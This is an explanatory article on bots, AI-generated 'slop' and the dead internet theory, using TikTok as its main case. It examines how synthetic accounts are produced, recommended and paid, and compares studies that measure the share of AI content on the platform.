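# Bots, AI-generated content and the loss of trust online, with TikTok as the example

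## Bots, synthetic accounts and the idea of a mostly automated internet

A bot is an online account whose posts or reactions come partly or wholly from software. Bots have been active on social media for more than a decade. *When Nobody Around Is Real* (2026), a study of an app on which one human talks to dozens of AI characters, notes that bots write and spread content and also start and end online relationships. Generative AI, meaning models that create text, images, audio or video on request, has since made plausible faces, voices and prose cheap to produce. People now disagree about how much online content still comes from humans and how that doubt affects trust between strangers.

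A TikTok user in Singapore may see an unfamiliar presenter confidently reading a news item that starts from a real event, and be unable to tell whether the presenter exists. The News International's *98% of fake TikTok news anchors are AI, study finds* (2026) summarises an investigation of a network of 30 accounts on the short-video app, which posted more than 550 videos between October 2025 and June 2026. The investigators found that 98% of the presenters were AI-generated and that nearly nine in ten videos contained false or misleading claims about Singapore and Malaysia.

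The viewer in this example did not ask to see the presenter. A recommender, which is software that predicts what a person will keep watching, picks the videos in TikTok's main stream, the For You feed, and most of them come from accounts the viewer does not follow. Even a brand-new account that follows nobody receives a full stream of videos. (*Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) describes a study by the video-editing company Kapwing of what TikTok shows to such accounts.) On a feed of friends, an impostor must first win a place among accounts the reader has chosen, which often belong to people the reader has met. A synthetic presenter on TikTok does not need to do this, because one video that holds attention can reach a large number of people who know nothing else about the account and have nobody to ask about it.

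### Operator, production and truth

Calling the Singapore videos "fake" conflates three questions: who or what operates the account, how the content was made, and whether it is true. Almost any combination of answers is possible.

Olivia Moore, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, used ChatGPT and $100 to create Janie, an influencer who does not exist. Janie gained 1,300 followers on TikTok and nobody noticed she was fake, according to Qué!'s *La influencer falsa de inteligencia artificial que sumó 1.300 seguidores en TikTok* (2026). The account is synthetic because it presents a non-existent person, whether a human or a program does the posting. Whether it was also a bot depends on how much of the work Moore left to software. The audience was small and some followers may have been bots, so the lack of complaints is weak evidence that a popular synthetic account would also go undetected.

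In *dead internet*, the blogger Brad Salomons (2026) says he writes every post himself but has his own program announce them on social media, because he is bad at remembering to do it. The program is little more than a calendar and uses no AI. Readers who follow its links reach human writing through an automated post.

Inventing a person does not require AI either. In *How Much of the Internet Is Fake?* (New York magazine, December 2018), Max Read mentions a Russian troll who used a real photograph of a Brazilian man to pose as an American supporter of Donald Trump. Read also lists people who pretended to be AI assistants to make technology companies look more advanced than they were.

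Whether a video is synthetic is a separate question from whether its claims are true. The false stories in the Singapore network opened with real events, so a single video could contain both true and false claims. Synthetic presenters fronted nearly all the videos, but about a tenth of the videos contained no false or misleading claim, so most of that tenth must have shown an invented presenter making statements that the investigators did not fault. *GLP-1 Apps are Using Sobbing AI-Generated Women To Market Their Products* (Dupré, 2026) reports a similar mixture in TikTok advertising, where companies promote weight-loss-drug trackers, AI companions and "wellness" services with synthetic images of women in tears. The apps may well do what the advertisements promise, even though the women are not real.

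Some AI-generated content is popular even though it deceives few people. Jean Philanthrope, a moustached AI character who shadow-boxes in a tweed suit in front of generated landmarks, has about 238,000 followers on Instagram, according to LADbible's *People are concerned the 'dead internet theory' is finally coming true* (2026). Many commenters point out that he is AI-generated, while others seem not to realise or say they do not care.

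"AI slop" is low-quality AI-generated content made in bulk to collect views, though people often use the term more broadly. Each study of slop draws the boundary differently. Which of the three questions matters most depends on what is at stake. An advertiser who pays for views needs to know whether humans are watching, someone reading about an election needs to know whether the report is true, and someone about to send money to a new friend online needs to know whether that friend exists.

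### From the Inversion to the dead Internet theory

The suspicion that machines make up most of the internet is older than convincing AI video. For a time in 2013, bots posing as people accounted for about half of YouTube's traffic, and the company's engineers worried about what would happen if the share rose further. *When the Internet Is Mostly Fake*, an On the Media radio interview with Read, explains why. YouTube's fraud detection used machine learning to sample behaviour on the site. It treated the majority pattern as legitimate traffic and flagged the minority pattern as probable bots. If bots became the majority, it would classify their behaviour as normal and start to exclude humans. The engineers called this hypothetical event the Inversion, though it never quite happened.

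The New York Times described the episode in August 2018. One of Read's former employees recalled in Hmm Daily's *no one is prepared to come to grips with unreality* (2018) that the passage haunted many readers, including Read. In an essay that December, Read used the term "the Inversion" more loosely. He wrote that the internet had passed it in 2018 as a matter of perception, not "in some strict numerical sense". He could no longer reliably tell the authentic from the inauthentic, and he expected that people would soon routinely disbelieve real images.

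Much of Read's evidence concerned advertising fraud. In two schemes, Methbot and 3ve, the operators infected 1.7 million computers with malware and directed them to empty websites that imitated publications such as Vogue and The Economist. The infected machines faked clicks and mouse movements, and advertisers lost $36 million. Axios' *The overwhelming fakeness of today's internet* (2018) presented the essay as a warning to companies, which struggle to make decisions for human customers when bot activity dominates their metrics. The fraud is good evidence of fake audiences but much weaker evidence of fake conversation, because a bot that loads a page to trigger an advertisement writes nothing for anybody to read. Read was also imprecise about bot traffic, writing in one paragraph that bots form the majority of web traffic in "some years" and in the next that they outnumber humans "more years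 than not".

Versions of the dead internet theory had circulated on forums such as 4chan since the late 2010s, according to The Week's *What is the dead internet theory?*. In 2021, three years after Read's essay, a user called IlluminatiPirate combined them in a long post on the forum Agora Road's Macintosh Cafe, titled "Dead Internet Theory: Most Of The Internet Is Fake", and cited the essay in support. IlluminatiPirate claimed that the internet had "died" around 2016 or early 2017 and, in a passage that appears in Built In's *What Is the Dead Internet Theory?*, compared it to a hot-air balloon that might look gigantic but had nothing inside. The post appeared more than a year before the public release of ChatGPT.

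The Atlantic's *The ‘Dead-Internet Theory’ Is Wrong but Feels True* brought the idea to a wider public that same year. It opens with a group of Twitter accounts that had similar girlish names and posted variations on one sentence. "I hate texting i just want to hold ur hand" received 16,000 likes, a version about moving in together nearly 33,000, and one about kissing more than 48,000. Believers pointed to the accounts as possible proof, but near-identical posts could come from a network of bots or from people copying a formula that had just earned someone else thousands of likes. Live Science's *What is the dead internet theory?* makes a similar point about the wider web, where popular posts keep resurfacing and human writers follow search-engine rules so closely that their articles read as if a robot had written them.

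The full theory is mainly about motive. According to it, the US government wants to control opinion and corporations want to sell more, so together they have replaced the internet that users built with an empty one full of bot impostors. The New Atlantis, a magazine on technology and society, notes that this plot would explain many grievances at once, such as why "all the cool people get banned", why online culture has gone stale and why the worst influencers rise to the top. Its article likens the theory to creepypasta, a genre of internet horror legend that people write partly for fun, and concludes that it is not true, "at least not yet".

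The same observations have a more mundane explanation that requires no plan. Prospect's *Is anyone out there?* (2024) traces the automated activity to advertising money. Some people post slop because a platform shares revenue with popular pages, others run fake accounts that boost the posts, and click farms imitate viewers because advertisers pay per view. These groups don't need to know each other. Governments do use bots for propaganda, but there is no good evidence of a joint project to replace the internet's human users.

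The lean version of the theory leaves out the conspiracy and keeps the observation that much online activity is automated and people often cannot tell which part. The computer scientist Hal Berghel defended a version of this kind in the January 2026 issue of IEEE Computer, according to his university, UNLV. He argued that it had predicted how generative AI now helps disinformation networks produce and spread synthetic news. Even this version claims less than people tend to assume. In *The dead internet theory makes eerie claims about an AI-run web*, published in The Conversation, two AI researchers stress that the theory does not really claim that most of a person's own interactions online are fake.

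The strength of the lean claim depends on what one counts. LADbible defines the theory in terms of traffic, whereas Salomons takes it to mean that a random piece of content has a roughly even chance of coming from a bot. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was referring to accounts when he wrote in September 2025 that he had never taken the theory seriously but that there now seemed to be "a lot of LLM-run twitter accounts" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind ChatGPT). The bot shares of traffic, content and accounts can differ widely. *When Nobody Around Is Real* cites an estimate by the researchers Ng and Carley that bots generate roughly 20% of social media conversation about global events, which is a large share but far from a majority.

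A large number of bots also does not mean they have much influence, because posts that nobody reads cannot change anyone's mind. In *The 'Dead Internet Theory' and the rise of synthetic politics*, the political researcher Mimi Mihăilescu finds the theory disturbingly useful for understanding digital politics, but suspects that its new credibility leads people to overestimate AI's political power.

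### Trust in people and trust in systems

Read concluded that the internet had lost trust, not truth. By trust he meant the sense that people and things online "are what they represent themselves to be". More generally, trusting a person or system means relying on them to behave as expected, without being able to check this fully beforehand and with something to lose if they do not. The Singapore viewer who repeats the presenter's story to her family is trusting in this sense, and would not need to if she could verify the story at a glance.

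*AI and Trust*, a 2023 essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, distinguishes interpersonal trust from social trust. Interpersonal trust is trust in someone one knows. It concerns that person's character and intentions more than any particular act, and it rests on morals and reputation. Social trust is the ability to rely on strangers whose motives are unknown, and it rests on laws and security technologies that make people behave predictably. A friend or the post office can take a parcel across town, but only the post office's arrangement can grow into a worldwide delivery service. Schneier also gives the example of taxi driving, which used to be among the most dangerous professions in the United States. He says Uber changed that because its app keeps driver and passenger under constant surveillance and has them rate each other, so they don't need to know each other. The drawback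 of social trust is that rules that work at scale take little account of context and can build in prejudice.

Clive Robinson, a reader commenting on the essay, objected that most of this is not trust. He argued that real trust involves choosing, whereas people get into cars without making an active choice, because accidents are rare. The objection has some force as a point about the word, but the broader sense is more useful for a video feed because viewers seldom decide to trust a clip. They rely on it without thinking, and this reliance becomes apparent only when they start to doubt it.

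A platform such as TikTok cannot run on interpersonal trust, because hardly anyone knows the people on their For You feed. It needs other ways to make strangers reasonably reliable, such as rules, moderators who enforce them, verification badges, public counts of followers and likes, and comments from earlier viewers. These do roughly the same job as Uber's star ratings, but an Uber rating belongs to one identifiable driver who loses income if it falls, whereas an operator with 30 accounts can lose one and keep using the other 29. People can also buy the counts. Read cites a price of $15 for 5,000 YouTube views in 2018, and the buyers often believed that the views came from real people. Bots therefore do damage both through what they post and by faking the signals that viewers use to judge everyone else.

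Synthetic people also exploit a confusion that Schneier describes. Because the word "trust" covers both friends and services, people treat companies as friends when they are only services, and he expected AI systems that talk like a person to make the mistake more common. A synthetic woman who weeps as she recommends an app invites the response a viewer would give a friend in distress. The viewer knows nothing about her that could justify that response, so any protection must come from the platform's advertising rules.

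Alexis Ohanian, co-founder of the discussion site Reddit, concludes that social media will have to become "verifiably human" (Rogelberg, 2025, *Reddit cofounder Alexis Ohanian says ‘so much of the internet is dead’*). He observes that people already get their best information in group chats. These small groups replace social trust with interpersonal trust, because their members know one another or can vouch for one another. They also bring back the old limit on scale, because members cannot learn much from one another about a stranger none of them has met.

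## How automated accounts on TikTok are made, spread and paid

Automated accounts on TikTok are usually run by people who want to make money from views. They use software to generate the text, speech and images, but decide themselves what it should make and when to make more. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) followed 354 of these accounts for a month for the research organisation AI Forensics. Their study, *Agentic AI Accounts*, gives the fullest description of such accounts.

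### The production cycle

One account in the study posted videos in which children fall into a hole, disappear under cement and are saved by a cat. The operator of such an account first picks a theme, often by copying a format already doing well. Commercial tools shorten this step by combining access to video models with a catalogue of plots and ready-written prompts (the text instructions that a model turns into a video), so the operator wastes less money on failed attempts. A language model can write the narration and a speech model can read it out. The video model then renders the scenes, usually in clips of ten seconds or less and often in several versions. The operator chooses among the versions, adds a caption and hashtags, and uploads the result.

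The operator then watches the view counts and uses videos that do well as templates for the next ones. Most of the content on the ten most-viewed accounts came from the same prompt or a slightly edited one. When a theme stops drawing views, the operator tries another. One account in the study moved from images of women to health advice and then to advertisements for supplements.

The evidence does not show that these accounts are "agentic" in the sense that software runs this whole loop alone. Stanusch and colleagues observed the accounts from outside, inferred automation from steady posting and repetitive content, and describe the accounts as semi-automated. The accounts are still bots, because software produces their posts.

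People who run these accounts say the work takes a good deal of human labour. Tang and Wikström, of Queensland University of Technology, interviewed several of them. One, Xiaonan, began making AI videos after an internet company laid him off, and now runs six TikTok accounts with more than 100,000 followers each. He works out which prompts, headlines and hashtags perform best and how to avoid platform rules, and sells this knowledge to a private chat group. Other operators take popular videos from Douyin, TikTok's mainland Chinese version, mute them, add AI narration in languages such as French or Indonesian, and post them on accounts aimed at different countries. They call such a set of accounts, which can number in the dozens, an "account matrix".

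An AI agent could now compare the view counts and pick the next plot, but an adult still has to hold any account that TikTok pays. Checking the content also takes a person's time, but operators can skip it. *After One-Click Video* (Zou and Xu, 2026) describes a team that has made professional short videos for more than ten years. A five-minute animated science video used to take the team five days. Since September 2026, a language model has written programs that draw such videos frame by frame. The team can now finish three to five a day if Zou checks each one, or twenty if nobody checks for quality. These figures come from one team, but they suggest that an operator who doesn't care whether videos are accurate can make several times as many as an equally well-equipped operator who does.

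### How a new video finds viewers

A new account has no followers, so TikTok's recommender tests its videos on users to find an audience. Zou and Xu describe a process known in the industry as a traffic pool. The platform shows a new video to perhaps a hundred people who might like it. If they respond better than viewers of similar videos do, it shows the video to about five hundred more, then to a larger group, and stops when a group loses interest. The numbers are illustrative, and Zou and Xu base the description on their experience in the industry, not on documents published by TikTok or any other platform.

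This system rewards volume because each upload is another chance to reach a large audience, and little is lost when one fails. Suppose, for illustration, that every video has an independent 1% chance of reaching a large audience. Someone who posts four videos a month would have about a 4% chance of at least one hit. The busiest account that Stanusch and colleagues followed posted 374 videos in a month, which would give it a 98% chance at the same odds.

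The odds of a video reaching a large audience differ greatly between accounts. Posting in bulk gives an operator more attempts, but the operator still needs a theme that people will watch. The most active account, which imitated news footage, had 99 videos with more than 10,000 views. Another account posted 187 videos of fantasy scenes and female bodies, and only one got more than 10,000 views. Accounts that posted more got more views, but the correlation was weak (0.20), and none of the ten most active accounts was among the ten most viewed.

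Once a viewer has responded to a theme, the recommender supplies more of it. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (Baumann, Arora and colleagues, 2025; journal version February 2026) measured how fast this happens by using a sock-puppet audit, in which researchers run fake users and record what a platform shows them. Between June and August 2024, the researchers ran 42 bots through American servers and gave each an interest in gaming, food or both. A language model checked each video's description and hashtags for a match with the bot's interest. If the topic matched, the bot liked the video, watched it again and followed its creator; otherwise it moved on after 5 to 10% of the running time.

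TikTok began to favour the chosen topic after an average of 66 videos for gaming bots, 140 for food bots and 93 for bots with both interests. Over whole runs, typically a week and about 3,000 videos, 67% of the videos shown to gaming bots matched their interest, compared with 52% for food bots. Food made up less than 4% of the videos in several of the gaming bots' feeds, so the food bots' feeds differed greatly from what TikTok showed other users.

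The audit probably overstates how fast an ordinary feed narrows, because its bots liked every matching video and followed every creator, and human viewers are less consistent. *AutoLike* (2025), a paper on a tool for similar audits, cites an earlier analysis of real TikTok data in which 30 to 50% of videos were personalised and likes and follows had the largest effect. Baumann and colleagues also lack a neutral feed for comparison, because TikTok removed the bots with no particular interest.

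In the audit, videos in a feed also had fewer likes on average as the feed filled with the bot's chosen topic. This matters for automated accounts because a recommender that serves a narrow taste has to go beyond the most popular videos, which may be one reason small accounts that repeat a single format can find an audience.

### What happens when uploads multiply

Trial viewing takes up viewers' time, which a platform cannot increase. In a simulation published in October 2026, Zou and Xu modelled what happens when uploads grow but viewing time does not. At the start, 5% of new videos are good and the rest are mediocre. Trials show each video to 100 people in the first round, 500 in the second and 2,500 in the third. The total number of trial views in each round stays fixed, as does the number of good videos, while the number of mediocre videos grows.

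Nearly everything that survives all three rounds is good until output reaches three times its original level. At ten times, only about 12% of what survives is good, and at a hundred times, about 0.1%. In an interactive version that adds departing users and falling advertising income, the system stops picking out good videos once output rises above three to five times its original level.

Part of the decline comes from noise. When more videos share the same trial views, fewer people judge each one, so luck affects the result more. Good videos also become rarer among the candidates, which makes the results of even an accurate trial less reliable. Zou and Xu give the example of a trial that passes 90% of good videos and 10% of mediocre ones. If 5% of uploads are good, about 30% of the videos that pass are good. If 0.05% of uploads are good, that share falls below 0.5%.

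The threshold of three to five times depends on inputs that Zou and Xu chose for illustration, not fitted to any platform's data. When they halved or doubled one input at a time, the point at which good videos fell below half of the survivors ranged from about three to forty times the original output. Setting three inputs in the platform's favour at once raised it to between fifty and nearly two hundred times. The model also assumes that the platform learns about quality only from trial viewers. A real platform can check an account's record or screen videos with software before anyone sees them. Zou and Xu answer that software screening can block rubbish but cannot tell an excellent video from an adequate one.

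"Good" in this model does not mean human-made, so the simulation does not forecast how much AI content TikTok will show. It provides reasonable support for the idea that easy uploading weakens selection by trial, but it cannot show how close TikTok is to the limit. In the variant closest to the accounts in this section, the extra videos are just good enough to pass the trials, and tripling output leaves good videos as about 7% of those that pass.

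### The 354 accounts in the AI Forensics study

Stanusch and colleagues found the accounts they studied by training a TikTok feed, much as the audit bots had. They opened a new account in Italy, watched a few dozen AI-generated posts from accounts they already knew, and then scrolled through the For You feed in three two-hour sessions in July and August 2025. They watched posts that looked AI-generated to the end and skipped the others within five seconds. They found 383 accounts this way and could monitor 354 of them from 13 August to 13 September.

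The method shows which AI accounts TikTok recommends to someone who watches AI videos, but not how common such accounts are on the platform. It also shaped the sample. Italian was the second most common language, at 22% of accounts, and the team warns that its feed drifted towards images of women because team members had watched some of them in full.

The accounts had published 43,798 posts and collected 4.5 billion views. The 4.5 billion is almost certainly a lifetime total, though the press often treated it as one month's views. The OECD's *AI-Generated Harmful Content Spreads Widely on TikTok*, an automated digest of news coverage, does the same, and also notes that TikTok disputed the claims. The study's executive summary dates all the posts to the monitored month, but its results section places only 9,898 of them there. The ten most-viewed accounts gained about 346 million views between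 them during the month, and the tenth had 14 million. For the total to reach 4.5 billion in that month, the other 344 accounts would have needed an average of 12 million views each, almost as many as the account in tenth place.

Operators had created 65% of the accounts in 2025, and 79% of the accounts displayed only AI-generated posts. About two-thirds kept to one format. During the month, 123 accounts published nothing, which fits a pattern of operators trying a theme and abandoning it. By mid-November, 68 of the original 383 accounts had become inaccessible, though an outsider can't tell whether TikTok or the operator removed them.

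The most-viewed accounts mainly posted toddlers, animals, cartoons and clickbait stories. Nearly a third of the accounts sexualised women's bodies, and some of these showed figures with childlike features, which TikTok forbids. Eight accounts specialised in antisemitic stereotypes. Others imitated news reports, and one of these got more than 85 million views across 1,333 videos before it became inaccessible in October. Only 16.5% of posts with comments had at least one early comment that mentioned AI or questioned whether the video was real, though the share was higher for political content and imitation news.

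The study's two figures on labelling look inconsistent at first. AI Forensics' *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* (2025), the project's web page, lists among its findings that TikTok labels less than 1.38% of this content as AI-generated and that 55% of it has no label. The figures fit together because creators can label their own videos. Stanusch and colleagues checked 25,150 posts, with these results:

| Status of the post | Posts | Share |
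|---|---|---|
| No label or disclosure | 13,934 | 55.4% |
| Creator used TikTok's official label | 7,630 | 30.3% |
| Creator mentioned AI in the caption or hashtags | 2,946 | 11.7% |
| TikTok added its own label | 347 | 1.4% |
| TikTok's system marked the post as not AI-generated | 293 | 1.2% |

Creators disclosed about 42% of the posts themselves. The 1.38% figure slightly understates TikTok's performance, because the platform has less reason to label a video whose creator has already done so. Among the 14,574 posts that creators left undisclosed, TikTok labelled only 347, or 2.4%.

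### Where the money comes from

TikTok pays some creators directly through its Creator Rewards Program. Applicants must be adults with at least 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the last 30 days (TikTok, 2024). Each video must run for at least a minute and get at least 1,000 views on the For You feed, according to Backstage's *6 Ways to Cash in With TikTok’s Creator Rewards Program*. These rules exclude most bulk AI content. Of the 354 accounts, 129 had enough followers, 89 of those also had enough views, and 62 of those had made at least one video longer than a minute. Only 13% of all posts were eligible. Most ran for five to eight seconds, the length of a single generated clip. The operator with the rescuing cat reached the one-minute minimum by joining two renderings of the same plot into one video.

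A rough break-even calculation shows why an operator might find these videos worth making. Stanusch and colleagues listed late-2025 prices for video models of $0.08 to $0.40 per second. *TikTok creator fund*, a guide by the marketing agency Embryo, reports payouts of $4 to $8 per 1,000 views. The table combines these figures for a one-minute video and ignores the operator's time.

| Price per second | Cost of one minute | Views needed at $8 per 1,000 | Views needed at $4 per 1,000 |
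|---|---|---|---|
| $0.08 | $4.80 | 600 (TikTok's minimum is 1,000) | 1,200 |
| $0.15 | $9.00 | 1,125 | 2,250 |
| $0.40 | $24.00 | 3,000 | 6,000 |

At the middle price, thirty videos cost $270. One of the busiest accounts in the study averaged 915 views per post. At that rate, thirty videos would get about 27,000 views and lose money. The account with the imitation news footage averaged about 23,400 views per post, so thirty videos would earn roughly $2,800 to $5,600. This illustrative example overstates the operator's likely earnings because it assumes that the account already meets the entry conditions and that every view counts for payment, whereas TikTok pays only for views it considers "qualified".

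Payout rates also change. Under TikTok's earlier Creator Fund, which divided a fixed sum among participants, one well-known creator's pay fell from about 5 cents to 2.5 cents per 1,000 views as more people joined, according to Zou and Xu. At the lower rate, the $9 video would have needed 360,000 views. IBTimes UK's *TikTok Creators' Rewards Programme Faces Drastic Pay Reductions* also reports cuts under the current scheme. Eligibility may matter more than the rate. Storrito's *How TikTok's AI Rules Affect Creator Rewards Program Eligibility*, a software vendor's blog post, states that TikTok now excludes videos made entirely with AI. If so, any video that TikTok recognises as fully generated earns nothing, and operators have a financial reason not to label their work.

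Selling goods avoids these conditions. McIntyre (2025), a reporter at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, describes accounts that earn a commission on other companies' products through TikTok's affiliate programme. Some are also paid by CapCut, a video editor with the same parent company as TikTok, when templates they design become popular. In the AI Forensics sample, only 12 accounts posted advertisements or sponsored content. The business seems to have grown since then. 凤凰网科技's *社交媒体带货博主注意了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report from July, describes brands that publish hundreds of AI-generated sales videos a month to avoid paying human presenters. It also mentions a maker of AI videos whose account showed tens of thousands of dollars in merchandise sales, of which the maker keeps only a commission.

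Other operators earn money from people who hope to do the same work. In the AI Forensics study, 38 accounts used their profiles to promote AI tools or paid courses on viral content. Xiaonan and two partners also sell classes. During a live-streamed tutorial with over 1,000 viewers, he said he had earned more than $5,500 from TikTok in one July. The figure is plausible for six large accounts, but he had an obvious incentive to make the work look lucrative. The pattern had already appeared on Facebook. Koebler (2024), in *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From*, traced strange AI images there to creators in India, Vietnam and the Philippines. Facebook was paying these creators, who had learned the method from YouTube influencers and guides sold on Telegram.

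Many of the people on Xiaonan's course are housewives, students or unemployed, according to Tang and Wikström. One creator said that some of them also drive for Uber or sell goods in the street, and a stay-at-home mother found the work more pleasant than driving passengers or delivering food. A few hundred dollars a month would not support a professional video team, but it can be enough for someone with these alternatives. This helps explain why bulk production continues even though most posts earn nothing directly.

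An operator can also sell the account itself. Its followers do not have to agree to the sale and may not notice the change of owner, so a large, harmless account can become valuable to someone who wants to run a scam or spread propaganda.

### AI-generated doctors

An operator can build an audience quickly by borrowing the authority of doctors. For Science Feedback's *Beware of AI-generated doctors giving health advice on social media* (2026), fact-checkers searched TikTok for "doctor advice", then followed the app's suggestions for similar accounts. Within a few hours, they found 18 accounts whose videos showed AI-generated doctors. Most had several hundred thousand followers, and two videos on one account drew more than 14 million views.

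Some of the doctors in the videos were copies of real ones: Garth Davis, a weight-loss doctor, and Paul Zalzal and Brad Weening, two orthopaedic surgeons who host the podcast *Talking With Docs*. One copy of Zalzal wore a cap with the podcast's logo. The fake Weening claimed that turmeric lowers blood sugar. Studies of one of turmeric's compounds give this claim some support, but turmeric cannot replace diabetes medication. In another video, a man in surgical scrubs said that raw cacao and beetroot could "unclog your arteries", for which there is no credible evidence.

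Viewers usually believe a doctor on TikTok because the scrubs and title suggest someone who is trained, licensed and can be punished for bad advice, rather than because they trust that doctor's character. Schneier calls this social trust. A synthetic doctor has the scrubs and title without any of these safeguards. If the video copies a real doctor, it also exploits a reputation that the doctor spent years building, and the doctor may lose patients' trust over advice they never gave.

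Most of the 18 accounts did not openly sell anything. Science Feedback suggests that the operators wanted to build a following first and profit from it later, through Creator Rewards or by selling the accounts. Several had far more than the 10,000 followers that Creator Rewards requires, and the videos that the fact-checkers analysed ran for over a minute. This fits that explanation but does not prove it. Two accounts in the AI Forensics study built an audience with health advice and then began to advertise real supplements. Their engagement then fell steeply, either because viewers lost interest or because TikTok limited the videos' reach.

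TikTok removed the accounts that broke its impersonation rule after Science Feedback reported them. In July 2026 the company said it would test better detection of accounts dedicated to AI-generated spam about medicine, finance and politics, according to Search Engine Journal's *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics* (2026). TikTok did not explain how it would decide which accounts qualified or what it would do with them.

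## How much of TikTok is synthetic, and how that is measured

Nobody outside TikTok knows how much of its content is AI-generated. Published figures range from 0.5% to 59%, largely because each is a share of something different. The lowest is a share of the posts uploaded on one day in April 2024, and the highest is a share of the first 500 videos TikTok showed one new account in May 2026.

Counts of fake accounts reveal little about what people watch. Suppose 99 people on a small video app each upload one video in a week, while a bot uploads 99. The bot makes up 1% of accounts and half of uploads. It gets 1% of the views if each of its videos gets 10 views and each of the others gets 990, and 99% if those numbers are reversed. Tubefilter (2026) reports that TikTok removed 86 million fake accounts in the first three months of 2026, but that figure doesn't measure how many fake accounts remained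 or how many views fake accounts received.

### What a new account sees

The 59% comes from Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report*. In May 2026, Kapwing opened a new TikTok account, scrolled through the first 500 videos in its For You feed and judged 294 of them, including the first, to be AI slop. A new account is a useful test because TikTok has no data yet on the viewer's tastes, so it relies on generally popular videos and on the account's location and language.

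Kapwing also counted slop by topic. Its researchers chose 20 popular categories, picked at least three popular hashtags for each and checked 10,742 videos featured on the hashtags' pages. The children's category had the highest share of slop, at 57.4% (1,147 of 2,000 videos), followed by science and education (35.0%), health (33.8%) and history (33.5%). Nine of the 20 categories exceeded 10%. Fitness, music and fashion were below 2%, and fashion was the lowest at 1.3%.

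These shares depend heavily on the choice of hashtags. Of 100 videos under #cartoonkids, 97 were slop, compared with about one in ten under #babytok. Hashtag pages may also over-represent slop, because people who make it in bulk often add as many tags as they can. One video, in which Sesame Street characters miscount cookies, had dozens of keywords in its caption.

The feed test found more slop than the hashtag counts can easily explain. Even a feed made up entirely of videos like those in the children's category would have been 57.4% slop, and any fashion or music videos should have lowered that share. TikTok's recommender may favour slop within each topic, much of the slop may belong to topics outside the 20 categories, or the test account may have been unusual.

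The test's main weakness is that it relied on one account. If the 500 videos were independent random draws, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way. But a feed adapts to its viewer, and in the sock-puppet audit by Baumann and colleagues, adapting took far fewer than 500 videos on average. A tester who pauses to decide whether a video is AI-generated may look interested in AI videos. Kapwing's description of its method doesn't include the viewing times or the account's country.

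Kapwing describes slop as "careless, low-quality content", but it counted any video with obvious AI-generated visuals, plus low-quality compilations with clearly AI-generated scripts and voices. The 59% could therefore overstate the amount of slop, because a careful AI animation would count, and understate the amount of AI-generated content, because a fake that the reviewer took for real footage would not.

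Constantin points out that Kapwing sells video-editing tools and has a commercial interest in human-made content, though TikTok had not publicly disputed the findings. A subheading in the report also wrongly puts the share of slop at "one in three", directly above text that gives 59%, the figure supported by the count of 294 out of 500. The subheading may be left over from Kapwing's *AI Slop Report* on YouTube, which found that 33% of a new account's first 500 Shorts were "brainrot", meaning compulsive, nonsensical videos that are often made with AI.

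In that YouTube test, 104 of the 500 videos (21%) were AI-generated. The gap between 21% and 59% is too wide to be due to chance in samples of this size. But Kapwing ran the YouTube test in October 2025, seven months before the TikTok one, so some of the gap may reflect the growth of AI video in between. Constantin describes YouTube's enforcement as tougher than TikTok's and cites YouTube's removal of 16 channels in January 2026. Those removals came after the YouTube test, so they cannot explain its lower figure.

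Kapwing's test is good evidence that AI videos can dominate a new user's feed, but it does not show that they usually do. It also provides little evidence about the feeds of long-time users.

### Search results

In *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) studied search before investigating the 354 accounts, because search results depend less on what an account has watched than a feed does. In June 2025, they opened accounts that appeared to be in Spain, Germany and Poland, and searched for 13 hashtags on subjects such as health, history, the Pope and Donald Trump. Two people independently judged the top 30 results for each search without seeing the captions or AI labels. They disagreed on about 10% of an initial sample and about 4% of later items, and discussed each disagreement.

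About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI-generated images or video (183 of 720 on 16 June and 161 of 690 ten days later). More than 80% of these came from accounts that post mainly or only AI content. The share on Instagram was far lower. The study's text gives 4.9%, but its counts for the three countries add up to 19 of 690 results, or 2.8%.

This share also depends on the definition of AI-generated content. Of the 344 AI items on TikTok, 101 mixed AI-generated images with other material. Counting only fully generated items would lower the share from 24% to 17%. But Stanusch and colleagues largely left out AI-generated voices, and including them would have raised the share. They also counted a video each time it appeared in a search, and 31% of TikTok results were duplicates. This is reasonable for estimating what searchers see, but the sample contained fewer different videos than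 its size suggests.

The hashtags probably pushed the figure up, because the team chose them partly for subjects on which AI images had already gone viral, such as the "Balenciaga Pope" meme. A year later, Kapwing found shares of about 34% for health and history, but the two studies used different hashtags and counting rules, so the difference does not establish growth.

### Misleading posts

Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) reports that 24% of misleading posts on TikTok contain AI-generated images or video. This is a different measure from the search audit's figure of a quarter.

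Science Feedback and its partners collected about 3.3 million posts from six platforms in October 2025. They searched in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain for keywords about the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. For each platform and country, they drew 500 posts at random, weighted by views, so that a video with a million views was 100 times as likely to enter the sample as one with 10,000. Professional fact-checkers judged whether each post was misleading and, if so, whether it contained AI visuals.

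Of the TikTok posts left after the researchers excluded irrelevant, abusive and borderline ones, 25% were misleading. Since 24% of the misleading posts had AI visuals, about 6% of the posts on these topics were misleading and visibly AI-generated. The total share of AI content could be much higher, because the fact-checkers did not look for AI in accurate posts. The choice of keywords also affects these figures. Half were neutral, such as "migrants", and the rest were either ambiguous or typical of misleading claims, such as "climate scam".

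According to Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*, the misleading AI posts in the sample had about 34 million views, 69% of them on TikTok. Only 16.5% of these posts carried a label. The page gives labelling rates of 14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook, 0.9% for YouTube and zero elsewhere, but an overall rate cannot be higher than the rate on every platform. The platform figures add up to about 16.5%, so each is probably the platform's labelled posts as a share of the misleading AI posts on all platforms. If so, TikTok's own labelling rate was higher than 14%.

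### All uploads

*Just Another Hour on TikTok* (Steel, Ruths and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to counting everything on the platform. The researchers worked out how TikTok creates each post's ID number, which let them search for every possible post from a given period instead of relying on TikTok's search function. They estimate that users uploaded 269 million posts in 24 hours in April 2024. In TikTok's own data, 0.5% of the posts they could retrieve were marked as AI-generated.

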